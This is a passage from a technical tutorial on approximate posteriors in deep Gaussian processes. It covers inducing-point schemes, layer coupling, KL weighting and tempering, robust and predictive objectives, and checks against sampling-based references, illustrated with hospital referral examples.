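|---|---|---|---|
| DSVI | 13.4 ± 8.0 | 0.0000020 | 0.00011 |
| Linked inducing points | 36.3 ± 3.6 | 0.0022 | 0.050 |

The first layer's variance is about 1,100 times larger under the linked scheme than under DSVI. A joint Gaussian over the inducing values of both layers gave a first-layer variance of 0.000042, about 21 times the DSVI value, so it recovered only a small part of the variance that the linked scheme did.

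The higher bound suggests that the linked posterior is closer to the exact one, though a bound can also rise because training finds better kernel settings. There is no exact variance to compare with. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues tried to obtain a reference by sampling but found the available software too unstable. The table reports the variance of individual layers, not of the prediction, so a hospital cannot tell from it whether its referrals would change.

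Ober and Aitchison (2020), in *Global inducing point variational posteriors for Bayesian neural networks and deep Gaussian processes*, point out a limitation of the linked scheme. Each function depends only on the values just before and just after it, so functions in non-adjacent layers remain independent. Their alternative places inducing inputs only at the bottom of the stack and passes them up through sampled functions. If $U_{l-1}$ are the sampled values that reach layer $l$, each unit's inducing values have the distribution

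$$q(u_l\mid U_{l-1})=\mathcal N(\Sigma_l\Lambda_lv_l,\;\Sigma_l),\qquad \Sigma_l=\big(K(U_{l-1})^{-1}+\Lambda_l\big)^{-1}.$$

This is the formula for Gaussian process regression on artificial outcomes $v_l$ with noise precision $\Lambda_l$, and training adjusts both. The kernel matrix depends on the values sampled in the layer below, so a change in an early layer alters the distribution of every later one. With Gaussian noise, the exact posterior of the last layer given the earlier ones has the same form. The approximation reproduces it when the inducing inputs are the training inputs and the last layer's artificial outcomes and noise match the real ones. Each layer is Gaussian given the one below, but the whole posterior is not Gaussian.

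Ober and Aitchison tested how this choice affects predictions in a gap in the data. They drew 40 inputs from the ranges −4 to −2 and 2 to 4, and generated the outcomes from a cubic function with added noise. Posteriors with independent layers fitted the observations but gave unreasonable error bars in the gap. The global scheme came closest to the reference, which was computed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method. The models were Bayesian neural networks, which place a probability distribution over the network's weights. These are deep Gaussian processes with a particular kernel, but the result might differ under the squared-exponential kernels that most deep Gaussian processes use.

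They also found that the bound for independent layers fell rapidly as linear networks became deeper. The same happens in the example of added corrections. With a single observation and the same prior and noise variances, the gap between the bound and the log evidence grows from 0.83 for two layers to 3.84 for five.

On the five smallest UCI regression datasets in Ober and Aitchison's benchmark, two- and five-layer deep Gaussian processes with global inducing points had better bounds than DSVI in almost every case. The test likelihood did not always improve, and DSVI was occasionally very slightly ahead. Ober and Aitchison attribute this to model misspecification, since a closer approximation to the posterior of a wrong model need not predict better.

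### Coupling the layers with a Gaussian

In *Beyond the Mean-Field*, Lindinger, Reeb and colleagues (2020) keep a Gaussian posterior over the inducing values but allow covariances between layers and between units. Their fully coupled version uses a single covariance matrix $S$ for all the inducing values in the model.

This would seem to make training harder, since DSVI relies on integrating out each layer's inducing values separately. Lindinger and colleagues proved that the integral still has a closed form given the hidden values. For two layers with one unit each, the computer samples a hidden value $\hat h$ with mean $\mu_1$ and variance $v_1$, as before. It then uses the following mean and variance for the output:

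$$\hat\mu=\mu_2(\hat h)+\frac{c}{v_1}(\hat h-\mu_1),\qquad \hat v=v_2(\hat h)-\frac{c^2}{v_1},\qquad c=w_2(\hat h)^\top S_{21}\,w_1(x).$$

Here $S_{21}$ is the block of $S$ containing the covariances between the two layers, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the layers' interpolation weights. Setting $S_{21}=0$ gives DSVI.

In the earlier training step, the hidden value had mean 0.4 and variance 0.04, the draw was 0.7, and the last layer had mean 0.9 and variance 0.05 at that draw. With $c=-0.03$, the coupling lowers the output's mean by 0.225 to 0.675, because the draw is 0.3 above its mean. It also reduces the output's variance at that draw to 0.0275. If $\mu_2$ rises by 0.75 per unit of hidden value, the change in the mean exactly cancels the effect of the draw. The variance of the output function is then 0.0275, compared with $0.05+0.75^2\times0.04=0.0725$ without the coupling.

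Coupling can therefore reduce the variance of a well-constrained prediction while each layer stays uncertain. For a patient far from the first layer's inducing inputs, $w_1(x)$ approaches zero and the adjustment disappears. The last layer may still have a larger variance than under mean-field, because it did not have to become deterministic to fit the data. Far from the inducing inputs of every layer, both approximations return to the prior.

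The full covariance matrix requires a lot of computation. Lindinger and colleagues inspected its trained values and found that the large covariances between different units were those linking units in the same position in successive hidden layers and those linking each hidden unit to the output. They kept only these entries, which form diagonal stripes and an arrowhead when plotted, and called the result the stripes-and-arrow approximation.

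For two hidden layers of five units, one output unit and 128 inducing points per layer, the costs compare as follows:

| Posterior | Non-zero blocks of 128 × 128 | Non-zero entries | Time per training step, relative to mean-field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field | 11 | 180,000 | 1 |
| Stripes-and-arrow | 41 | 670,000 | about 2 |
| Fully coupled | 121 | 2,000,000 | about 6 |

Lindinger and colleagues report 510,000 entries for the stripes-and-arrow matrix, which matches a count that includes the arrow on only one side of the diagonal. They found the fully coupled model hard to train with standard optimisers because it had many local optima. They switched to natural gradients, which take the geometry of the distributions into account but made each step even slower.

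The sparse pattern may not suit every model. Lindinger and colleagues expected the stripes partly because their hidden layers had linear means, which pass each unit's value to the unit in the same position in the next layer. The approximation also needs hidden layers of equal width. If a model uses zero means or its layers vary in width, there is less reason to expect these covariances to be the ones worth keeping.

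### Tests near the training data and away from it

Lindinger and colleagues compared the methods on eight UCI datasets. To test interpolation, they held out a random 10% of the data. To test extrapolation, they projected the inputs onto a random line, sorted the examples along it, trained on one half and tested on the other. They repeated each test ten times. The extrapolation test is closer to the situation of a hospital that applies its model to patients from a different population.

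On random splits, stripes-and-arrow and mean-field had almost the same test log-likelihood. For three-layer models, their averages differed by at most 0.05 on seven datasets. Stripes-and-arrow was clearly worse on Naval, with 6.25 compared with 7.05 for mean-field, and Lindinger and colleagues reported convergence difficulties in two runs there.

The difficulty of the extrapolation test depended so much on the direction of the random line that the average likelihoods had large standard errors. Lindinger and colleagues therefore compared the methods within each split and calculated the share of test points to which the structured model gave a higher likelihood. The table shows these shares for three-layer models, with standard errors after the ±. The last column compares the fully coupled and mean-field models when both use natural gradients.

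| Dataset | Points where stripes-and-arrow beat mean-field | Average gain in log-likelihood | Points where fully coupled beat mean-field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 55% ± 4 | 0.036 ± 0.029 | 58% ± 4 |
| Energy | 73% ± 5 | 0.500 ± 0.202 | 70% ± 5 |
| Concrete | 57% ± 4 | 0.036 ± 0.060 | 56% ± 2 |
| Wine | 57% ± 4 | 0.004 ± 0.003 | 57% ± 3 |
| Kin8nm | 36% ± 3 | −0.040 ± 0.024 | 59% ± 2 |
| Power | 44% ± 6 | 0.005 ± 0.096 | 68% ± 3 |
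| Naval | 67% ± 6 | 0.693 ± 0.527 | 24% ± 7 |
| Protein | 49% ± 3 | 0.033 ± 0.014 | 50% ± 1 |

Stripes-and-arrow did better on five of the eight datasets (Boston, Energy, Concrete, Wine and Naval) and worse on Kin8nm. But Lindinger and colleagues called a result significant if the share of points on which stripes-and-arrow did better was more than one standard error from 50%. With ten repetitions, a method with no advantage would pass that test on about one dataset in six. The share exceeds 50% by two standard errors only on Energy and Naval, and the average gain in likelihood exceeds zero by two standard errors only on Energy and Protein. Energy is therefore the only dataset with solid support on both measures. On Wine, stripes-and-arrow did better on 57% of the points but improved the average likelihood by a negligible 0.004.

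In the last column, full coupling helped on Kin8nm and did badly on Naval, the reverse of the stripes-and-arrow results. The optimiser or the choice of covariances evidently matters as much on these datasets as whether the layers are coupled at all. Models trained with natural gradients also extrapolated worse overall than those trained with the standard optimiser, and Lindinger and colleagues could not explain why.

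Adding depth did not reliably help either. In the extrapolation test, a single-layer sparse Gaussian process had a higher average likelihood than every deep model on Energy, Power and Naval, although the standard errors were large. A hospital that expects unfamiliar patients should include a single-layer model in its comparison.

Lindinger and colleagues also included a baseline that samples the inducing values instead of fitting a Gaussian to them. It had the best likelihood on most datasets with random splits. In the extrapolation test, stripes-and-arrow beat it by more than one standard error on five datasets, with shares of 58% to 64%, and lost on Kin8nm. The sampler may not have converged, so this result does not show that a more flexible posterior extrapolates worse. On a single-layer model, whose optimal posterior over the inducing values is provably Gaussian, the sampler produced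 samples that were not Gaussian.

### The calibration plot and the per-point comparison

The most direct evidence that the mean-field model is overconfident is a plot of squared errors against predicted variances in the extrapolation test. Away from the training data, its average squared error exceeded its predicted variance. The single-layer model's variances matched its errors, but both were large. The stripes-and-arrow model fell between the two, with more accurate means than the single-layer model and more accurate variances than the mean-field model.

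The plot uses Kin8nm, however, the one dataset on which mean-field won the per-point comparison, with a higher likelihood on 64% of the points. The two results are compatible. Suppose that two models make the same predictions, with Gaussian errors of variance 1. One reports the correct variance and the other reports 0.75. The overconfident model gives a higher likelihood whenever the squared error is below

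$$\frac{0.75\,\log(1/0.75)}{1-0.75}\approx0.86,$$

which happens for about 65% of points. On these it gains a little from its narrower distribution. It loses more on the remaining 35%, and its average log-likelihood is lower by 0.023.

The share of points won can therefore favour a model because it is overconfident, since it counts how often one model does better and ignores by how much. The calibration plot compares the typical size of the errors with the variance, which is the comparison a hospital needs if it refers patients when the expected squared error exceeds a limit. By this measure, the overconfident model in the example has errors a third larger than its variance implies.

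Overconfidence cannot explain the whole Kin8nm result, though. Mean-field's average log-likelihood was also higher there, by 0.040 with a standard error of 0.024. If that difference is real, mean-field must have another advantage, perhaps more accurate means. The average likelihood depends on the quality of both the means and the variances, so a model can score higher and still predict variances that are too small far from the data. A plot for one dataset cannot show how common this is, and the per-point shares on the other seven datasets do not measure calibration.

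### When a collapsed layer affects the prediction

A model with collapsed hidden layers is effectively a single Gaussian process applied to inputs that have been through a fixed, learned transformation. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues accept that the collapse may not be a problem in practice if the only aim is a high marginal likelihood. For a hospital, it is a problem if the compositions that the posterior discarded would have made different predictions.

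Discarding a composition does not always change the model's predictions. In the sign example, all four combinations map every input to itself, so keeping only one leaves the prediction and its variance unchanged. The loss matters only when interpreting what an individual layer does.

Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues fitted a heartbeat recording with a first layer that stretches or compresses time and a second that describes the signal. Many combinations of timing and signal explain the same recording. The model recovered a wide range of them when its layers were correlated, but converged to nearly a single one when they were independent. A cardiologist who read the timing off the first layer of the independent model would see far too little uncertainty, even if the fitted signal was perfect.

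Other discarded compositions give the same predictions for the training patients but different predictions for a new one. The collapse then removes part of the predictive variance. For the earlier new patient, the true variance was 2.85 but the mean-field variance was 1.90, so a hospital with a referral threshold of 2.5 would wrongly keep that patient. Ober and Aitchison's gap experiment shows the same failure in a trained model.

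A small hidden variance at the training inputs cannot distinguish these situations, so the builder has to look at predictions for patients in gaps and beyond the edges of the data. Restarts also help, because separate mean-field runs may converge to different compositions. Suppose two runs predict 1 and 3 for the same patient, each with an epistemic variance of 0.3. Weighting the runs equally gives an epistemic variance of $0.3+1=1.3$, where the extra 1 comes from the disagreement between the runs and neither run's variance includes it. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they may all have found the same solution.

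Refitting with the stripes-and-arrow posterior is a more direct check and takes about twice as long per step. The builder should keep the architecture and data splits the same, and compare the fitted noise and kernel settings as well as the variances, since different settings can change the variances. If the referral list for unfamiliar patients barely changes, the collapse probably matters only for interpreting the hidden layers.

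There is little recent evidence to replace such a check. In reviewing earlier work, Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues (2026) cite the studies of layer collapse by Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues and by Popescu and colleagues, but no newer replication. The later work they cite on posteriors, including a 2024 diffusion-based method and its 2026 follow-up, replaces the Gaussian with more flexible distributions. Their own experiments use a mean-field posterior and random test splits, the setting in which Lindinger and colleagues found almost no difference between the approximations.

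## Setting the weight on the KL term

Every bound so far subtracts the KL terms at full weight, but many programs first multiply them by a factor β. Van der Lende, Ferrao and Müller-Hof (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes*, include this factor in their standard bound for a deep Gaussian process. With $f$ standing for all the unknown function values, the tempered bound is

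$$\mathrm{ELBO}_\beta(q)=\mathbb E_q[\log p(y\mid f)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q(f)\,\|\,p(f)).$$

In a deep model, β multiplies every layer's KL term. Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary bound. Practitioners usually choose β by comparing scores on validation data, and the best-scoring value is often below 1. A value below 1 can shrink the epistemic variance severalfold while the scores hardly change.

### What a tempered bound approximates

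Dividing the bound by β and collecting terms gives

$$\tfrac1\beta\,\mathrm{ELBO}_\beta(q)=\log Z_\beta-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\beta),\qquad p_\beta(f)=\frac{p(y\mid f)^{1/\beta}\,p(f)}{Z_\beta},$$

where $Z_\beta$ is the constant that makes $p_\beta$ integrate to 1. If the hyperparameters are fixed and $q$ can be any distribution, the best $q$ is therefore $p_\beta$, the likelihood raised to the power $1/\beta$ times the prior. A β of 0.1 has the same effect as entering every patient's outcome ten times. With Gaussian noise, it is also the same as updating the function with a noise variance of $\beta\sigma_n^2$ instead of $\sigma_n^2$. When β is below 1, the objective can exceed the log evidence, so it is no longer a lower bound.

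Suppose 20 patients have identical test results and so share one function value $f$, with prior variance 1 and noise variance 1. The tempered posterior variance of $f$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+20/\beta}.$$

The table also gives the true coverage of nominal 95% intervals, averaged over functions drawn from the prior:

| β | Variance of f | Predictive variance | Coverage for a new outcome | Coverage for f |
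|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1.005 | 94.5% | 47% |
| 1 | 0.048 | 1.048 | 95.0% | 95% |
| 5 | 0.200 | 1.200 | 96.2% | 99.9% |

Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 cuts the epistemic variance almost tenfold, and the interval for the function then misses the true value more than half the time. But coverage for new outcomes falls by only half a percentage point, and the expected test log-likelihood by about 0.001 per patient, because most of the variation in outcomes is noise.

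Trained models show the same insensitivity. *Parametric Gaussian Process Regressors* (Jankowiak, Pleiss and Gardner, 2019) compared ordinary sparse variational training with a version that replaces the distribution over inducing values with a single point, which amounts to setting $S$ to zero. Averaged over 12 regression datasets, the full distribution improved the test log-likelihood by only about 0.05 per example, because most of the predictive variance was noise in both cases.

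### Tempered and cold posteriors

Much of the research on this subject concerns cold posteriors, which also raise the prior to a power:

$$p_T(f)\propto\big[p(y\mid f)\,p(f)\big]^{1/T},\qquad T<1.$$

If the posterior is Gaussian, this keeps its mean and multiplies its whole covariance by $T$. Tempering changes the mean as well, but it reduces the variance only where there are data. The difference is large for an unfamiliar patient. In the earlier example of a single observation at $x=0$ with noise variance 0.01, and with an inducing point at the observation, the variances of the function are:

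| x | Tempered, β = 0.1 | β = 1 | Tempered, β = 5 | Cold, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.048 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The tempered and cold posteriors with a factor of 0.1 agree at the observation. At $x=3$, the cold posterior's variance is a tenth of the prior variance, although the data contain almost no information there. A result about cold posteriors is therefore weak evidence of how a KL weight will affect predictions for patients far from the data.

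The sparse variance formula explains the tempered columns. With fixed hyperparameters and Gaussian noise, the best covariance of the inducing values is

$$S_\beta=\Big(K_u^{-1}+\frac1{\beta\sigma_n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)w(x_i)^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

β enters the variance only through the learned part, $w(x)^\top S_\beta\,w(x)$, which vanishes far from the inducing points, so no choice of β can change the variance there. Elsewhere β can move the variance only between $r(x)$ and the prior variance.

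### Deep models and learned hyperparameters

This protection does not carry over to a deep model, where an unfamiliar patient may have a familiar hidden value. Take a zero-mean hidden layer that maps the 20 patients to 0, and put the last layer's only inducing point there. For a distant patient, the hidden layer returns to its prior, so the hidden value is a standard Gaussian. If the kernel settings are 1 and the 20 outcomes average zero, the variance of the output function is

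$$1-\frac{1-S_\beta}{\sqrt3},$$

which is 0.43 at β = 0.1, 0.45 at β = 1 and 0.54 at β = 5. A hospital with a threshold of 0.5 on this variance would refer the patient only at β = 5. In a single layer the variance would be 1 in all three cases.

β also affects the two kinds of collapse. In the earlier formula for the variance of a hidden value under mean-field, tempering replaces $\sigma_n^2$ with $\beta\sigma_n^2$. The example with a hidden variance of 0.0001 would fall to 0.00001 at β = 0.1, so a small weight makes layer collapse worse. A large weight pulls every layer towards its prior and makes posterior collapse more likely.

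Learning the hyperparameters adds another effect, even in a single layer with an exact posterior family. Suppose a large dataset consists of pairs of patients with identical test results, with a kernel value of zero between pairs and a true kernel variance and noise variance of 1. For β up to 1.5, maximising the average tempered bound gives

$$\hat\sigma_n^2=\frac{1}{2-\beta},\qquad \hat\sigma_f^2=\frac32-\frac{\beta}{2(2-\beta)}.$$

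For a new outcome from a pair in the training data, the results are:

| β | Fitted noise variance | Fitted kernel variance | Epistemic variance | Predictive variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.47 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 1.48 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1.5 or more | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

At β = 0.1 the function follows the noise in each pair, so the noise estimate is also too low. From β = 1.5 upwards the model collapses and treats everything as noise. For a patient unlike any pair, the predictive variance is 2 at every β, but β can change the epistemic part through the kernel variance. That part falls from 1.47 at β = 0.1 to 1, and then to 0 once the model collapses.

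An ordinary calibration test would reveal the miscalibration in this example, unlike in the one with fixed hyperparameters, because the squared errors at β = 0.1 are nearly three times the predicted variance. The miscalibration is more or less visible depending on how much data the model has for each function value it must learn.

### Why a small weight often improves test scores

Setting β = 0.1 often works better than β = 1, although there would be little reason to expect this if the model were right and the inference exact. There are several competing explanations, mostly from work on Bayesian neural networks.

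The simplest case where a β below 1 helps is when the noise variance is set too high. If the modeller fixes it at 1 when the true value is 0.1, tempering with β = 0.1 gives exactly the right posterior for the function. But the predictive variance still includes the wrong noise variance, so it is better to correct the noise variance itself.

Data curation can have a similar effect. If a dataset keeps a scan only when three independent annotators agree on its label, the label carries the information of three observations, which corresponds to β = 1/3. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) reviews this and other explanations based on a wrong likelihood. Another attributes the effect to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training images. Augmentation explained most of the effect in one 2021 study, but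 a 2022 study still found an effect after treating augmentation in a principled way.

The prior may also be at fault. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports that colder posteriors performed better in Bayesian Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, on a set of small video games. It also cites a proof that tempering does not affect predictive performance under certain conditions, including a large sample. That proof gives little reassurance when data are scarce, as they are at the start of reinforcement learning or for a rare patient group.

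Other explanations attribute the benefit of a small β to the approximation. Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2025), in *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, studied models with far more parameters than examples and an approximate posterior that gives every parameter the same variance. They proved for a regression model that the ordinary bound then favours a posterior variance close to the prior's, which causes underfitting. For an image classifier trained on 1,000 images, the solution with the highest ordinary bound had a test accuracy of 28.6%. Multiplying the likelihood term by the number of parameters per example, here equivalent to a β below 0.001, raised the accuracy to 87.3%. In their approximation to a Gaussian process, the same change gave good variances near the data but left them too small far away. A deep Gaussian process with a full covariance in each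 layer is much less restricted, so such an extreme β would be hard to justify.

In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) analysed linear regression in which every weight has the same prior variance. They found that, even when the model is correct, the mean-field predictive variance is on average at least as large as the exact one for test inputs distributed like the training inputs. Cooling can correct this excess, but the mean-field approximation must then be too narrow in other directions. On several UCI datasets, the temperature that best matched the exact predictions was below 1 for familiar inputs and often above 1 for unfamiliar ones.

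The earlier model with two layer corrections, $a$ and $b$, shows what this means for a KL weight. With noise variance 0.211, the mean-field variances are:

| Quantity | True variance | Mean-field, β = 1 | Mean-field, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b, for the observed patient | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| New patient who shares only a | 2.90 | 2.09 | 2.00 |

Halving β makes the variance exactly right for the observed patient but less accurate for the new patient. The change would improve the score on a validation set that resembles the training data.

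Cheng and colleagues compare these explanations most directly. They trained image classifiers on three datasets without augmentation, using seven inference methods and four families of prior. The choice of prior family made little difference. The benefit of cooling was large for mean-field methods, mixed for a method that fits a Gaussian around a single solution, and weaker for methods that train several interacting networks. Since the data and likelihood were the same throughout, curation alone cannot explain the differences between methods. They did not test temperatures above 1 or unfamiliar inputs. They also studied cold posteriors only in neural networks, so it is still unknown how much each cause contributes in deep Gaussian processes.

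### What theory says about tempered deep models

Most of the mathematical theory concerns KL weights above 1, whereas practitioners usually set the weight below 1. In *Deep Horseshoe Gaussian Processes*, Castillo and Randrianarisoa (2024) raise the likelihood to a fixed power below 1, which is equivalent to a KL weight above 1, mainly because this simplifies the proofs. Their prior on the kernel's lengthscale parameters lets the model ignore irrelevant inputs. They prove that the posterior concentrates around the true function at nearly the best possible rate, even when the function's smoothness and layered structure are unknown.

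Such structure can greatly reduce the target error. If a function has two derivatives and depends on only one of ten inputs, the target error for $n$ patients shrinks as $n^{-2/5}$ instead of $n^{-1/7}$. With 10,000 patients, these factors are 0.025 and 0.27.

A rate does not help in choosing β, however. With $n$ identical patients in the conjugate example, the variance of $f$ is $\beta/(\beta+n)$. For large $n$, this falls as $1/n$ at every fixed β, but it is almost five times as large at β = 5 as at β = 1. The theorems also apply to the exact tempered posterior, not to a variational approximation of it. Castillo and Randrianarisoa extend their results to the ordinary posterior by adding a suitable prior on the noise variance.

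### Changing the loss instead of the weight

A KL weight changes the influence of every patient by the same factor. If the problem is a few badly recorded outcomes, a different loss function is more precise. Generalised variational inference makes this possible by treating the loss, the divergence from the prior and the family of distributions as three separate choices. Knoblauch (2019), in *Robust Deep Gaussian Processes*, applied it to DSVI by replacing the negative log-likelihood with robust losses such as

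$$\ell_c(y,f)=-\frac{p(y\mid f)^{c-1}}{c-1}+\frac1c\int p(t\mid f)^c\,dt,\qquad c>1.$$

With Gaussian noise of fixed variance, the integral does not depend on $f$, so the gradient of the loss for each outcome is the usual one multiplied by $p(y\mid f)^{c-1}$. At $c=1.5$, an outcome five noise standard deviations from the prediction gets about 0.2% of the weight of an outcome equal to the prediction. The average of this loss over a Gaussian $q$ has a closed form, so training works much as before.

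In this framework, tempering replaces the KL divergence with β times KL. Knoblauch argues for changing the loss to protect against a wrong model, and changing the divergence to adjust the shape of the posterior. Lowering β in response to outliers is counterproductive because it gives all the data more influence, including the outliers.

*Deep Sigma Point Processes* (Jankowiak, Pleiss and Gardner, 2020) compared a robust deep Gaussian process with the ordinary kind on 12 regression datasets. The ordinary model had the advantage of a tuned KL weight β, chosen from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1, while the robust model used β = 1. Among five methods ranked by log-likelihood, the robust model's average rank was 3.60 and the ordinary model's was 3.55, where lower is better. On the continuous ranked probability score, which penalises extreme errors less severely, the robust model ranked better, at 2.93 against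 3.66.

### Scoring the predictive distribution directly

Deep sigma point processes go further and drop the expected log-likelihood. The ordinary bound averages the log score over functions, while the new objective takes the log of the average:

$$\mathbb E_q[\log p(y_i\mid f_i)]\quad\text{becomes}\quad\log\mathbb E_q[p(y_i\mid f_i)].$$

In a single layer with Gaussian noise, let $\mu_i$ and $v_i$ be the function's mean and variance for patient $i$. The two data terms are

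$$\log\mathcal N(y_i\mid\mu_i,\sigma_n^2)-\frac{v_i}{2\sigma_n^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\log\mathcal N(y_i\mid\mu_i,\sigma_n^2+v_i).$$

The first term always decreases as $v_i$ grows, while the second increases until $\sigma_n^2+v_i$ equals the squared error. If the prediction is off by 1 and the noise variance is 0.1, the first term is highest at $v_i=0$ and the second at $v_i=0.9$. The second term therefore lets the function's variance adapt to the size of the errors in each region. In the single-layer experiments of 2019, this change moved most of the predictive variance from the noise to the function.

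With several layers, the average over hidden values has no closed form, and taking the log of a sampled average gives a biased estimate. Jankowiak and colleagues therefore replaced random sampling with a small set of trained points. For two layers with one unit each, the predictive density is

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{j=1}^J\omega_j\,\mathcal N\big(y\mid\mu_2(h_j),\,v_2(h_j)+\sigma_n^2\big),\qquad h_j=\mu_1(x)+\xi_j\sqrt{v_1(x)}.$$

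Training adjusts the weights $\omega_j$ and positions $\xi_j$ along with everything else. The objective is the sum of the log densities minus β times the usual KL terms, which now only regularise the fit. The value of β is chosen from 0.01, 0.05, 0.2 and 1.

Training with the predictive objective can produce good predictive scores, but the variance of the function no longer approximates a posterior variance. In the conjugate example, suppose the average squared error around the fitted mean equals the noise variance of 1. With β = 1, the predictive objective gives $f$ a variance of 0.24 for 20 patients and 0.023 for 2,000, while the exact posterior variances are 0.048 and 0.0005. The variance shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ instead of $1/n$. If the modeller had fixed the noise variance at 0.5, the variance of $f$ would approach 0.5 as the number of patients grew. More data would not reduce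 it below that, so it would be wrong to call it epistemic.

*Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors* (Lau, Knoblauch and Sharrock, 2026) applies the same idea without requiring the distribution over functions to be Gaussian. The distribution can then represent two explanations when outcomes split into two groups, whereas an ordinary posterior would concentrate on one compromise function. On traffic data from San Jose, the method improved the average test log-density by 0.13 with 200 training sensors and by 0.22 with 275. The predicted means were nearly the same as those of an ordinary Gaussian process, but the standard deviations varied from road to road even where sensors were plentiful. Lau and colleagues suggest that this reflects real differences in how variable the traffic is. If so, much of the extra variance is aleatoric, although it appears as uncertainty about the function.

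They also found that fitting the noise variance on the same data drives it to zero, because the distribution over functions can take over its role. They therefore set it on held-out data. Their method covers single-layer models, and they leave deep ones to future work.

A hospital that applies a threshold to total predictive variance can reasonably consider these objectives. But if it uses the epistemic part to identify patients for whom the model had too little relevant training data, it needs evidence that the epistemic part still reflects that lack of data.

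### Choosing β

Validation scores can rule out a bad β, but they cannot establish that the epistemic variance is right. The builder should test that separately:

1. **Check the weight in the code.** If a program sums the log-likelihood over a minibatch but forgets to scale it up to the full dataset, it multiplies β by the number of batches. With a million patients and batches of 10,000, an intended β of 1 becomes 100.
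2. **Fit a grid that extends above 1**, such as 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3, with several random starts each. Refit the hyperparameters every time, and keep the same training logs as before.
3. **Discard values with clearly worse validation scores.** Small differences should not decide the matter.
4. **Test the function with less noise.** Where repeated outcomes exist for the same inputs, compare the model with their average. In the conjugate example, the average of 25 new outcomes has a noise variance of only 0.04. A nominal 95% interval for it covers 84% at β = 0.1, compared with 94.5% for a single outcome. If there are no repeats, simulate outcomes from a known function at the real patients' inputs, refit at each β, and check how often the intervals contain that function.
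5. **Hold out whole groups**, such as one clinic or a rare diagnosis, and compare squared errors with predicted variances there. A random split mostly tests familiar patients, for whom a small β is most likely to look good.
6. **Refit on half the data.** The epistemic variance in well-covered regions should be larger than with the full dataset. A part that stays the same may be noise under the wrong label.

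Of the β values that pass validation, the one closest to 1 is the safest default because it departs least from the stated model. If only a small β passes, the builder should look for the cause before accepting it. Possible causes include a wrong noise variance, outliers and independent layers, and each has a more direct remedy than lowering β. The hospital should set its referral threshold only after choosing β, since changing β can change which patients the same threshold selects.

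## Checking the approximation against richer posteriors

Suppose that, for a rare group of patients, the average squared error is 0.4 but the model predicted a variance of 0.2. The model may be wrong for these patients, or DSVI may have approximated its posterior badly. Test error can't distinguish these explanations because it combines the effects of both. Fixing the model would require a different kernel or likelihood, whereas the approximation could be improved without changing the model.

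### One model, two posteriors

The builder can find out whether the model or the approximation is causing an error in the variance by computing the same model's posterior with a more accurate method and comparing the variances for each patient. If the approximation gives a variance of 0.2 for the rare group and the more accurate method does too, the error comes from the model, but if the more accurate method gives 0.4, the approximation has underestimated the variance.

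Accurate methods are slow, so the comparison usually has to use a subset of perhaps 300 patients. DSVI needs refitting on the same subset because the variance depends on the amount of data. Both fits should use the same depth, mean functions, kernel settings and noise variance, with β set to 1.

Averaging the variance ratio over patients can hide cases where the mean-field approximation understates the variance. In the earlier model with two layer corrections and a noise variance of 0.211, the mean-field variance is 1.9 times the true variance for the observed patient but only 0.72 times for the new patient. The comparison should therefore include separate ratios for common, rare and unfamiliar patients.

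Testing on a subset can also make DSVI look better than it would on the full dataset, because layer collapse gets worse with more data. Running the comparison with 150 and then 300 patients shows whether the ratios change as the subset grows.

### What each reference removes

| Reference | Assumption it removes | Error that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Global inducing points | Independence between layers | Gaussian shape given the layer below; too few inducing points |
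| Importance weighting | A close match between q and the posterior | A few draws carrying nearly all the weight |
| Implicit posterior | Any fixed shape for q | A poorly trained second network |
| Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Independence and Gaussian shape | Too few inducing points; unconverged or biased sampling |
| Full Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) | Independence, Gaussian shape and inducing points | Unconverged sampling |

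Ober and Aitchison's global scheme, which came closest to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in their gap experiment, requires the smallest change to DSVI. It takes more computation because each sample needs its own kernel factorisation in every layer after the first, whereas DSVI reuses one per layer across samples. The KL terms also no longer have a closed form, and estimating them by sampling adds noise to the gradient.

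Importance weighting keeps a simple $q$ but averages several draws inside the logarithm:

$$\mathcal L_K=\mathbb E\left[\log\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\frac{p(y,u_k)}{q(u_k)}\right],\qquad u_k\sim q.$$

With $K=1$ this is the ordinary bound, and it rises towards the log evidence as $K$ grows. Salimbeni and colleagues applied the idea to deep Gaussian processes in 2019, together with latent noise inputs, which are extra random inputs, one per patient, that allow skewed or two-peaked outcome distributions. These inputs change the model, so a DSVI fit without them would not be a fair comparison.

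Sauer and colleagues have used full MCMC for small deep Gaussian processes. It samples the hidden values of every training patient and needs no inducing points, so it is the only reference in the table that can reveal inducing-point error. Factorising one covariance matrix takes about 4.5 million operations for 300 patients but 170 billion for 10,000. The builder should run several chains from different starting points and compare their predictions. Comparing hidden values is less useful, because their signs can differ between chains without changing the predictions.

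### Sampling the inducing values

Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC) handles larger datasets by sampling only the inducing values. Havasi, Hernández-Lobato and Murillo-Fuentes (2018), in *Inference in Deep Gaussian Processes using Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, treat the inducing values $u$ as the position of a particle with momentum $r$. With unit mass, each step is

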